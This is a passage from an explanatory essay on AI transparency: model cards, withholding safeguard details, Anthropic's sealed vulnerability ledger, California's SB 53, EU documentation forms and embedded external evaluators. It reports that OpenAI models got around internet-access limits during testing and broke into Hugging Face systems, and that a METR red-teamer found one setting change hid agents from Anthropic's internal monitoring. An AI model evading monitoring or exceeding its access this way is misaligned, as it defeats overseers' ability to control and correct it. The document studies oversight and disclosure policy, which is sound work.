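Secrecy may also fail. Two master's students at Brown University reproduced GPT-2 and published their version, partly to show that withholding the original was futile. Details of safeguards are also hard to hide, because anyone with an account can send the model requests and see what it blocks.

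### What software flaws teach

Much of the debate about disclosure in AI borrows from computer security, where researchers publish the flaws they find after giving the software's maintainers time to fix them. Anthropic describes the usual convention in its first update on Project Glasswing, its program for securing important software. Researchers publish 90 days after finding a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch is available if that comes sooner. The 45-day delay gives users time to install the patch.

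The convention suits software because a repair often takes only weeks, removes the flaw completely and reaches users through automatic updates. It also sets a deadline, which is sensible because attackers keep looking for flaws. Suppose attackers have a 10% chance each month of finding a given flaw on their own. The probability that they have found it is 38% after four and a half months and 72% after a year. If AI tools raise the monthly chance to 30%, the probability after four and a half months is 80%.

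Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming that disclosure works in other fields as it does in software. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key. Owners had no cheap fix because they would have had to replace their locks, and locksmiths accused the researcher of irresponsibility. In a more extreme case, publishing how to enrich uranium in the 1960s would have helped countries build bombs without helping anyone build a better shelter. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, more often than publishing software flaws does. Their analysis deliberately leaves out the other benefits of openness, so it isn't enough on its own to decide whether to publish.

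A weakness in a chatbot's safeguards is generally harder to fix than a software flaw but easier to fix than a set of locks whose master key has been exposed. The developer can change a filter on its own servers within hours, and every user gets the new version at once. But a new filter may stop only some variations of a trick, and the same trick may work on other companies' models. If the weakness is in a model that people have already downloaded, the developer can't repair their copies.

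### A card, field by field

Applied to the parts of a model card, the four premises support withholding a few things and publishing most of the rest.

| Part of the card | Security cost of publishing it | What a developer can safely publish |
|---|---|---|
| Intended and out-of-scope uses | Very low | Everything |
| Results for groups of people | Low | Everything, with protection for people in very small groups |
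| Ordinary benchmark scores | Very low | Scores, versions, prompts, tools, attempts and computing effort |
| Sources of training data | Low, though the commercial and legal cost may be high | Kinds of source and their shares |
| Size, design and computing power | Low for ordinary misuse, higher if it helps others build a dangerous model | Approximate figures, or full ones after a delay |
| Conclusions about severe dangers | Usually low | The threshold, the conclusion and the reasons for it |
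| Hazardous test questions and answers | High | Number, format, difficulty and a redacted example |
| Safeguards | Low for their purpose and success rates, high for exact settings and working bypasses | What they cover, how testers attacked them and how often they failed |
| Unpatched flaws | High until users have installed the repair | Number, severity and date of disclosure |
| Protection of the weights | Low in outline, high in detail | The standard the company follows and who checked it |

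An intended-use statement doesn't help an attacker, because someone who wants to misuse a model doesn't need to know what it is for. Results broken down by group can reveal a weakness, as they did in OpenAI's card for its abuse-image classifier, but organizations can also use them to see where the tool needs more human review.

Disclosing test conditions is harmless for a mathematics benchmark but may be hazardous for a test of weapons knowledge, because the best prompts show readers how to get dangerous answers. A developer can still state how long the testers worked, which tools the model had and whether its safeguards were on.

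Developers need to be most careful about what they disclose when they describe safeguards. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, Anthropic names the three categories of cybersecurity misuse that it monitors, from plainly prohibited work to work that is usually harmless. It also explains that it isn't blocking these requests automatically, because only vetted defenders have access. This informs customers about the monitoring without showing attackers how to evade it.

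Whether to publish a filter's success rate is harder to judge. OpenAI published counts for the general picture filters on ChatGPT Images 2.0 but no figure for the biological filter. A miss rate might encourage an attacker to keep trying, but it doesn't reveal how to get past the filter. A company that relies on the filter needs the figure to decide whether to add a second filter.

Model weights are better compared to military secrets than to software. Shevlane and Dafoe cite the legal scholar Peter Swire, who observed that armies don't publish the location of their land mines because they have little to learn from outsiders. A company likewise gains little from publishing the layout of its defenses, but it can disclose that an outside firm tried to break in, with the date and general result, at very little risk.

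Most of the facts missing from current cards are among those in this table that pose little security risk if disclosed. IBM answered nearly all the questions in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, although it had less to fear from disclosure because its models are not among the most capable. Wan and colleagues consider it an open scientific question when transparency truly conflicts with other values.

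### Competition and safety in the GPT-4 report

OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 is the best-known case of a developer citing both competition and the safety implications of large models as reasons to withhold facts. It gave no details of the model's size, design, hardware, training computation, data or training method. OpenAI did not explain which details it withheld for which reason.

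Preventing ordinary misuse is a weak reason to withhold GPT-4's technical details. Anyone could pay to use the model, so a scammer would have gained nothing from knowing how many parameters it had. The details would mainly have helped organizations with thousands of specialized chips to build a similar model. That could be dangerous if those organizations are careless or if competition makes everyone hurry. But this argument applies to every fact that helps a competitor, so it could justify withholding almost anything of commercial value.

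The lack of a description of GPT-4's training data also hindered defenders. Outside researchers could not properly check whether the model had been trained on the questions used to test it, or why it treated some groups worse than others.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge at the time that competition was the more important reason for withholding details of GPT-4, although he expected safety to matter more as models improved. The secrecy was also of limited use, since Meta published the size, design and training computation of Llama 3.1 405B, a model of roughly the same ability, 16 months later in July 2024. OpenAI had said it planned to share more details with third parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of disclosure, but it did not set a date for reconsidering what the public could see.

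Critics charge that companies use security as an excuse for commercial secrecy. *Blueprints of Trust* argues that the industry habitually overclassifies its data, most of which comes from public sources, and that a model's value no longer lies in its basic design. Its researchers work at Red Hat, which sells open-source software and so has a commercial interest in openness. The charge is nearly impossible to prove or refute when a company cites both security and commercial secrecy for a whole list of omissions. A developer could answer it by briefly stating the reason for each one, such as "withheld to protect a trade secret" or "withheld until the flaw is repaired".

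### STREAM

STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six categories:

| Category | Criteria | What the developer reports |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test concerns, the scores that would indicate it, and a sample question |
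| Construction and grading | 9 | The number and type of questions, the scoring, and who or what graded the answers |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact version of the model, the safeguards in force, and how testers drew out its best performance |
| Model performance | 3 | Scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How people did on the same test, or why there is no such comparison |
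| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would prove it wrong, a forecast, the time allowed for analysis, and any disagreements |

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic graders, so few tests have to meet all 28. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point for each it partly satisfies, and nothing for the rest.

STREAM's questions about interpretation go furthest beyond an ordinary model card. In an invented example, a developer announces before testing that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert laboratory skills. A higher score would only call for more testing. Announcing the limit in advance prevents the developer from moving it after seeing the result. STREAM also asks how long staff had to interpret the results before release, so readers can judge whether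 anyone had time to act on a worrying score.

McCaslin and colleagues handle hazardous information in two ways. The first is redaction. In their sample question about altering a pathogen, they black out the pathogen, the alteration and the laboratory steps. Readers can still see how long a good answer is and that the question is about average in difficulty for the test.

Under attestation, a developer can leave a sensitive fact out of the report without losing points if it gives that fact to an independent body, such as a government safety institute, and says so. The independent body must then state what it saw. This can assure the public without giving attackers the details. The statement's value depends on its wording, because "we received the data" is a much weaker claim than "we examined the data and they support the conclusion".

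McCaslin and colleagues tried STREAM on several existing reports while developing it. Five people also used a late draft to score the same two recent reports, and the team clarified the wording in response. These trials tested whether scorers could apply the criteria consistently, so they aren't a ranking of companies.

STREAM measures only how well a developer reports its tests. A developer could earn full marks for a badly designed test, as long as it described the test well enough for readers to see the problem. Version 1 covers question-and-answer benchmarks, and McCaslin and colleagues consider it insufficient for experiments that measure how much a model helps real people. They think extending STREAM to areas such as cybersecurity would be fairly easy.

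Very little of what STREAM requires is hazardous to publish. The number of questions, the model version, the margin of error and the time allowed for analysis contain no information about weapons, so a developer can't reasonably cite security as a reason for omitting them.

### A public log of flaws

STREAM mainly describes tests that a developer has run by the time of release. *Blueprints of Trust* proposes the Hazard-Aware System Card, a document that the developer keeps updating after release. The card lists the hazards the developer knows about, how likely each is to occur, which safeguard addresses it, and what the developer repaired in each version.

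Software flaws have public reference numbers, called CVE numbers, that identify which flaw a notice refers to. *Blueprints of Trust* proposes similar numbers for AI safety failures, such as ASH-2025-0023 (ASH stands for "AI Safety Hazard"). No central body issues them, so each company would assign its own for now, which the paper concedes could lead to overlapping numbers and confusion.

In a hypothetical case, users find a way to get dangerously wrong medical advice from a health chatbot. The company gives the problem a number, adjusts a safeguard and the chatbot's standing instructions, and publishes a new version of the card with a short summary. A hospital that uses the chatbot then knows the earlier version had a problem and can check which version it is running. The problem might never appear in an ordinary system card.

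Under the proposal, a system's design, testing methods and general hazards would be public, but only trusted readers would see working attacks and filter settings. *Blueprints of Trust* supports this division by citing the history of open-source software, where public scrutiny exposed more flaws and sped up repairs.

Shevlane and Dafoe warn about this kind of analogy. Similar tricks may still work after a company adjusts a safeguard, so even a brief description of a "fixed" hazard could help an attacker. The risk seems worth taking if the description is general and the company warns other developers first, because customers can't protect themselves against a problem they have never heard of, and the attackers who found the trick already know it works.

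### What Anthropic published about Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and decided not to offer it to the public, largely because of its skill at hacking. It gave access to selected organizations through Project Glasswing so they could repair their software first. The model's system card was the first that Anthropic had published for a model without making it generally available.

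Anthropic published detailed results for Claude Mythos Preview in a model card of more than 240 pages. The card reports that the model solved every challenge it attempted on Cybench, a public hacking benchmark, in all ten trials, and that Anthropic used only 35 of the benchmark's 40 challenges because of limits in its infrastructure. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a technical post, describes a test with flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had since repaired. Mythos Preview turned them into working attacks 181 times, while the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. A footnote explains that the test left out some of the browser's normal defenses.

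More than 99% of the new flaws that the model had found were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details of nearly all of them. Carlini and colleagues described several without naming the software, and acknowledged that this made some of their claims difficult to verify.

All four premises hold for these flaws, at least for a few months. Most were presumably unknown to attackers, and the details would have saved an attacker the hardest part of the work. The maintainers could receive the details privately, so the public would have gained little protection from seeing them. Anthropic also set a limit of 135 days on withholding the details after reporting a flaw to its maintainers, so it didn't have to assume that secrecy would work forever.

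Because Anthropic withheld details, a bank that read the announcement had to decide whether to spend heavily on faster repairs without knowing if Anthropic was exaggerating. Spending could waste money, but ignoring an accurate warning could lead to a serious attack. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic was refusing to release details and effectively saying "trust us". He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

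### What outsiders could establish

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviews all the public evidence its researchers could find. It separates finding a flaw from exploiting it, two skills that the announcement had mentioned together.

The evidence on exploitation was good. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Most of these benchmarks use known flaws or purpose-built challenges, so outsiders could judge exploitation skill without seeing Anthropic's secret findings.

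The evidence on the model's ability to find flaws was much less clear, because no public benchmark was still hard enough to measure it. At 21 notable organizations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of the model, so part of the increase may have come from more searching rather than a better tool.

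Other evidence suggested that earlier models were already good at finding software flaws. The startup AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognizing a flaw can be much easier than finding it in a large program. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, received five reports from Mythos Preview, but only one described a real vulnerability, and it was minor. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, perhaps as good as an elite researcher, but that its advantage over earlier models was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered. Schneier's flat denial therefore also went beyond the public evidence.

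Anthropic could have reduced much of this uncertainty without revealing any flaws by giving Mythos Preview and an older model the same budget and the same programs, then publishing how many confirmed flaws each found. In the closest test it published, each model had one run on about 7,000 starting points in open-source software. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest levels of severity, against roughly 250 to 275 for each of the two older models. It also took full control of ten programs, which neither older model did. But not every crash is a security flaw, and the same number of runs can cost different amounts for different models.

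Some of the confusion came from mixing up model versions, not from secrecy. Outside testers had tried two versions of Mythos Preview, and the earlier one was about as good as GPT-5.5. People who quoted the earlier version's results thought Anthropic had exaggerated, but Glasswing's members had a much stronger version. STREAM's requirement to name the exact version would have helped.

The UK AI Security Institute had access to Claude Mythos Preview, so it could measure the model's performance on simulated multi-step attacks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports significant improvement on them. Readers still have to trust the institute, but it has much less reason than Anthropic to exaggerate.

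### "Research-sensitive" evidence

A less noticed omission in the Mythos Preview card concerns AI research. Anthropic's index of capabilities showed its models improving 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on the method. If the speedup had come from AI doing the research, it would have been a warning that progress could soon escape human control. Anthropic concluded that people had made the important advances.

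Anthropic gave four reasons. The most direct was a set of interviews with the staff involved, but Anthropic wrote that this was also the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details were "research-sensitive". That phrase could refer to a trade secret, a danger to the public or both, so readers face the same difficulty as with GPT-4.

The card adds that external reviewers received more detail, and refers readers to its section on outside testing. That section describes how well the model did on research tasks but includes no statement from a reviewer about who had made the advances. The kind of attestation McCaslin and colleagues propose would have needed only a sentence or two. To its credit, Anthropic identified the weak point itself and said it held the conclusion with less confidence than for any earlier model.

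### Opening the sealed findings

In April, Anthropic published a hash of each report on the software flaws and promised to publish the reports themselves later. A hash is a short string of characters that a function computes from a file of any length. Nobody can work back from the string to the file, or feasibly make a different file that produces the same string. Once a report is published, anyone can run it through the same function and check whether the result matches the string from April.

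A match proves that Anthropic had that exact file in April, but not that its contents are correct. Anthropic points out in a footnote that the files could even have been empty.

In May Anthropic opened a public ledger of these strings. Anthropic (2026) explains that an entry at first shows only the string and its date. The severity appears once the maintainers have received the report, and the software's name when the disclosure period ends. Anthropic never deletes a string, so it can't quietly drop findings that turn out to be wrong.

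In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, checked the ledger about five months after the launch. Of 26,153 findings, 2,736 had reached the ledger and 202 were listed there as fixed. The 26,153 figure is probably Anthropic's count of "candidates", which includes every possible flaw the model flagged before anyone checked it. If so, the low percentages reflect a shortage of human reviewers more than false claims.

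Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is more damaging. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. In April, Carlini and colleagues had reported that hired experts agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 cases. The two samples differ, and maintainers may play down flaws in their own software, but they also know whether an attacker could reach the faulty code. The ratings proved less reliable than the April figure suggested, and outsiders could not have known this while the findings were secret.

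Garrity also found that the ledger had more withdrawn or duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones, and took this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of reviewed findings were real. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when someone edits the report and it gets a new string. Other discrepancies are harder to explain, such as the 421 repaired flaws listed on Anthropic's summary page, more than twice the number in the ledger.

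Eighteen of the revealed flaws had been fixed before Anthropic reported them, so other people were finding the same flaws while its reports waited for review. Each month of delay made it more likely that attackers would find them too.

In its November 2, 2026 update, Anthropic lowered three of its totals, including the number of findings reported to maintainers, after discovering that many of the reports duplicated its other findings. Outsiders could not have spotted the duplicates in the sealed entries, which don't show the software's name or the type of flaw.

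## What the public, customers and regulators are each shown

Under tiered disclosure, a developer gives people different levels of detail about the same model, depending on what they need to know and how well they can protect that information. This relies on independent readers who can see confidential material. Such a reader, with access to Anthropic's sealed reports, could have found the duplicates without revealing any flaws to attackers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, calls for tiered disclosure together with independent evaluation.

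The two belong together because members of the public who can't see the evidence need to hear from someone who has seen it and doesn't work for the developer. Otherwise they learn no more from a tiered system than from secrecy.

### One test result, four readers

In an invented example, a company tests whether its model can solve practical problems in laboratory work with dangerous viruses. It switches off the safeguards and asks 200 questions. The model gets 124 right, or 62%, with a margin of error of about 7 points. Virologists averaged 45% on the same questions. Before the test, the company announced that it would treat any score above 50% as a sign that the model could seriously help someone with basic training. With the safeguards on, the model gives a usable answer to 3 of the 200 questions.

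| Reader | What the company shows | What the reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The scores and margin of error, the 50% limit, a redacted sample question, the three failures of the safeguards, and the decision to release the model with them on | Challenge the reasoning |
| Downstream provider | The same, plus which settings keep the safeguards on, how often they block harmless biology questions, and where to report a failure | Decide whether its product needs another filter |
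| Regulator | The same, plus the full internal assessment, any disagreements among staff, and the reason for each redaction | Check whether the company followed its own safety policy |
| Outside evaluator | The questions and answers, a version of the model without safeguards, and time to repeat the test | Find out whether 62% is right |

Nothing in the first row would help anyone make a weapon, so the public version can be fairly detailed. If the evaluator reached 74% by giving the model better tools, the company's figure would understate the danger, and the company should correct the public version while keeping the questions secret. As with attestation under STREAM, the evaluator should then tell the public what score it got and whether it agrees with the company's conclusion.

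A real public version looks much like the first row without the numbers. In the summary of its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones. Anthropic's reason is that Opus 5.5 did not improve on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold. Customers can also see from the summary that the model has the expanded biological safeguards of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The summary doesn't name the weaknesses. An evaluator who knew them could test whether a determined user can work around them.

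### What California makes public

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, and made part of the model card compulsory. It covers developers of frontier models. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in AGORA's database of AI legislation, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later training. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

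*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, requires every frontier developer to post a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the developer's website and contact details, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its published safety framework. Developers can meet the requirement by including all this in a model card or system card.

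Companies once decided when to publish a model card, and some did so weeks after releasing the model. SB 53 removes that choice for a new model above the threshold. It gives large developers more discretion over updates, because each explains in its own framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report.

Of the nine sections that Mitchell and colleagues proposed, California's SB 53 requires only the intended uses and a few of the model details. A developer can comply without publishing a benchmark score, an error rate for any group of people, or a description of the test data. Another California law, AB 2013, requires a high-level summary of the training data.

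The risk summaries are narrow too. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. A medical chatbot that harmed a thousand patients in separate incidents would fall outside the definition.

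### What only the state sees

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Any frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

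These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the office must send the legislature and governor an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. A customer could learn from the summary that there were six incidents, for example, but not whether its own supplier was involved.

Some serious events are never reported to the office. In 2026 OpenAI's models got around limits on their internet access during internal testing and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the hack and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. The law's definition of an incident probably explains the gap. Loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, and an attack on another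 company's servers may hurt nobody.

### Redactions

SB 53 lets a developer redact published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it in the published version, as far as those concerns permit. It must keep the unredacted text for five years.

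The labels on redactions should help readers tell whether a company is withholding a trade secret or information that could endanger the public. But nobody outside the company has to read the redacted text. SB 53 requires the developer to keep the full text but doesn't require sending it to the Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general could presumably demand it in an investigation and check whether the justification was honest.

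Redactions that a developer made specifically to comply with SB 53 are hard to identify. The best-documented redactions are in Anthropic's risk reports, which assess whether its models could cause a catastrophe and are published under the company's own Responsible Scaling Policy. One entry in the contents list of its earlier 2026 report reads only "[Appendix redacted]". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists "redaction scope and transparency" among the changes to the policy. According to the investment platform Webull, Anthropic must now disclose any redactions in its public reports, and it may divide the unredacted text among several outside reviewers.

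In the August report, Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring of AI agents inside the company doesn't cover all their activity and that there are simple ways to disable it. It left the specific weaknesses out of the public version to keep them out of search indexes and training data, as the blog ai.rud.is (2026) explains. This justification is unusual because the concern is partly that a future model could learn from the report how to avoid supervision. The blog calls the decision reasonable but also a notable gap in transparency. The redaction is a fair example of what SB 53 asks for, because the public knows what kind of information is missing and why.

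Outsiders have checked some of these redactions. METR (2025) read the redacted and unredacted versions of Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and found the redactions justified on balance. METR (2026) also received the unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) draws on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public text and on answers to more than two dozen questions. The reviewers tried to mark each conclusion that rested on nonpublic evidence. Readers of these reviews can learn what an informed critic thought of passages they can't see.

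The August report has less of this support. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Claude read and assessed an incident that is redacted in the report. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, can now demand an outside review of these reports but had not asked for one. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that he would at least ask for one next time. That seems right, since a company's own model is a poor substitute for an independent reader.

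### Enforcement in California

Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53's penalty clause, and penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation. The clause covers only large developers, so smaller frontier developers don't face this penalty, even though they have the same duty to publish their models' intended uses. No penalty case appears to have become public in the law's first 11 months.

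*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This criticism is especially strong for the published summaries, because someone who reads that a company assessed a risk and found it low can't tell whether the assessment took three months or an afternoon. SB 53 does protect employees who report dangers or violations, and employees are the people most likely to know about them.

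Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the general approach in *Trust but Verify*. Because companies hold most of the expertise, the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the means to check. Singer and colleagues see the law as a way to gather evidence for later rules. They want California to strengthen evaluation and ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The Hugging Face case supports them on the need for incident information.

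### The European form

The European Union distinguishes more finely between readers. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to the AI Act's rules for such models, includes a *Model Documentation Form*. Boxes beside each item show who may see it: the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that supervises these models), national authorities, or downstream providers.

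| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended uses and usage policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Types of training data and where they came from | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Computing power used in training | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Energy used in training | Yes | Yes | No |
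| Measures to detect bias in the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hardware and software needed to run the model | No | No | Yes |

If a model had 73 billion parameters, its developer would give the AI Office that figure but could tell a customer "50 to 100 billion". The range gives the customer a rough idea of the model's size and reveals less to competitors. This is a sensible way to protect a trade secret, and developers could use it in public cards too.

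Customers get their part of the form without asking, but authorities must request theirs, and national authorities must do so through the AI Office. A request must state its legal basis and purpose, and may cover only items strictly necessary for the authority's work at the time. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the officials to keep the information confidential and protect trade secrets.

The form has no field for test results. A company that builds hospital software on somebody else's model will learn from it which types of data were used in training, but not how often the model is wrong about elderly patients. The company can ask the developer for more. According to AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), signatories promise to give downstream providers any further information they need to understand a model's capabilities and limits. Signatories must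 respond within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances, and may still protect trade secrets. This helps customers if they know what to ask and the developer has run the relevant test. Documentation of severe risks applies only to the most powerful models and is covered in a separate chapter of the Code.

The entry on intended use also requires less than its name suggests, because the developer may describe the uses it forbids instead of the uses it intends. If the model's license makes both descriptions impossible, the developer can write "N/A".

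The public has no right to the completed form. Signatories must publish an address for requests, and the Code encourages them to consider publishing some of the form's contents. The AI Act separately requires a public summary of the training data. For an ordinary model, California requires developers to publish the intended uses and leaves customers to negotiate for the rest, while the EU gives customers a technical file that the public may never see.

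American customers have some bargaining power. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* suggests that buyers may come to expect transparency reports and risk assessments as a normal part of procurement, and that even startups may find it useful to adopt them. A large hospital group could require the European form, with a column of test results added, as a condition of its contract.

The duties behind the form have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No fine over model documentation appears to have become public by early December 2026. Outsiders can't easily tell which documents the AI Office has requested or read, because nothing in the form requires it to announce this.

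The Code exempts models released under a free and open-source license unless they pose systemic risk. Following the Code does not conclusively prove that a company has complied with the AI Act.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The act, which was amended to be closer to California's SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the act with the California and Illinois laws, since all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

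Illinois has the strongest requirement for checking developers' compliance. Its law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire a third party to audit them every year. This fills the gap that ARI found in SB 53, although the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

A federal law could replace all three laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, but that there are also signs of an emerging consensus on publishing safety frameworks. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it.

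### How much an evaluator needs

An audit requirement means little until somebody settles what the auditor may see. The EU Code asks for "appropriate" access without explaining it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels:

1. Minimal information: the evaluator sends the model questions and reads its answers, sometimes with its written reasoning. This might suit a minor update.
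2. Substantial information: the evaluator also sees some of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. This might suit a model that is clearly more capable than the last.
3. Comprehensive information: the evaluator has full access to the model's internals and can train it further. This might suit a very large jump in capability, or a case where the decision to release depends on the result.

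The information covers matters such as training data, safeguards and the company's own test results. An evaluator who knows how the company ran its tests can look for what those tests missed. Evaluators need time as much as they need information. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, both outside teams, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With so little time, a team may have to report a weak result without finding out whether the model or the test was at fault.

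Giving evaluators more access increases the risk of leaks. An evaluator who can study the filters will learn how to get past them, and one who works for several developers may unintentionally pass trade secrets between them. Charnock and colleagues answer that other industries manage such risks with temporary accounts, activity logs, confidentiality agreements and supervised reading rooms. Their argument is persuasive for documents, but some of the more advanced technical methods, which would let an evaluator run tests on secret data without seeing it, are still too slow or cumbersome for routine use at scale.

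### Assessors inside the company

Even full access to a model doesn't show evaluators how its developer uses it. Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that evaluators should work inside the company, with access comparable to that of employees who do similar work. Sensitive material then stays within the company, and the evaluators can question staff and follow up on unexpected findings.

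In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. The monitoring covered only traffic labeled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so changing one setting hid an agent from it entirely. METR thought some of the flaws it found would have been very hard to notice without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. Another flaw had left some agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours of METR finding it.

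The second attempt followed the attack on Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August instead of the two they had planned. They could not question the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Both assessments found information that no published card contained, but one person in three weeks, or a small team in six days, can examine only a fraction of a large company.

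The public value of such work depends on what the evaluators can publish. Charnock and colleagues distinguish between publishing nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, and a detailed report. They warn that stating only that a review took place could create "a false sense of security". A company could truthfully announce that independent experts had spent a month examining its monitoring, even if the experts had concluded that the monitoring didn't work. Readers who took the review as a sign of safety would be worse off than if the company had said nothing.

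A contract can produce the same result by accident. Some developers may agree to a review only if they can block publication of the findings, though the public would still learn the review's purpose and dates. Allowing this would bring in companies that would otherwise refuse, but they would be most likely to block unfavorable findings. A company that blocks findings should at least have to disclose that it did.

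OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood let it redact any nonpublic information except an agreed description of the work and its terms. The evaluators still published a detailed report, which discussed how much the redactions mattered. Charnock and colleagues want firmer rules, under which evaluators would publish in detail at least every three months and keep control of the text, while the company could remove sensitive facts but not merely embarrassing ones. The evaluators would also say whether any redaction affected their conclusions. That last rule would take little effort and is probably the most useful to outsiders, who can't judge the effect of redactions themselves.

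The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's has promised them ongoing access, with desks and company laptops. The usual comparison is with nuclear power, where the US regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at each plant. But those inspectors have legal authority to be there, while AI evaluators need the company's permission, so evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to soften their criticism.

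Evaluators' independence is also difficult in such a small field. Of the 13 people who wrote *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic and another has joined the California office that receives the incident reports. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators disclose any conflicts of interest and observe a waiting period before joining a company they have assessed. They reject a ban on everyone with past ties because too few experts would remain.

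California may make the arrangement compulsory. Legislators introduced a bill, AB 1, on December 7, 2026, and PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that it would place independent auditors inside the companies building the most advanced models. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports the bill if its technical problems are fixed, on the grounds that it would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been.

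### Is disclosure moving behind closed doors?

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) argues that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on private disclosure, which can't create the trust and accountability that public transparency makes possible.

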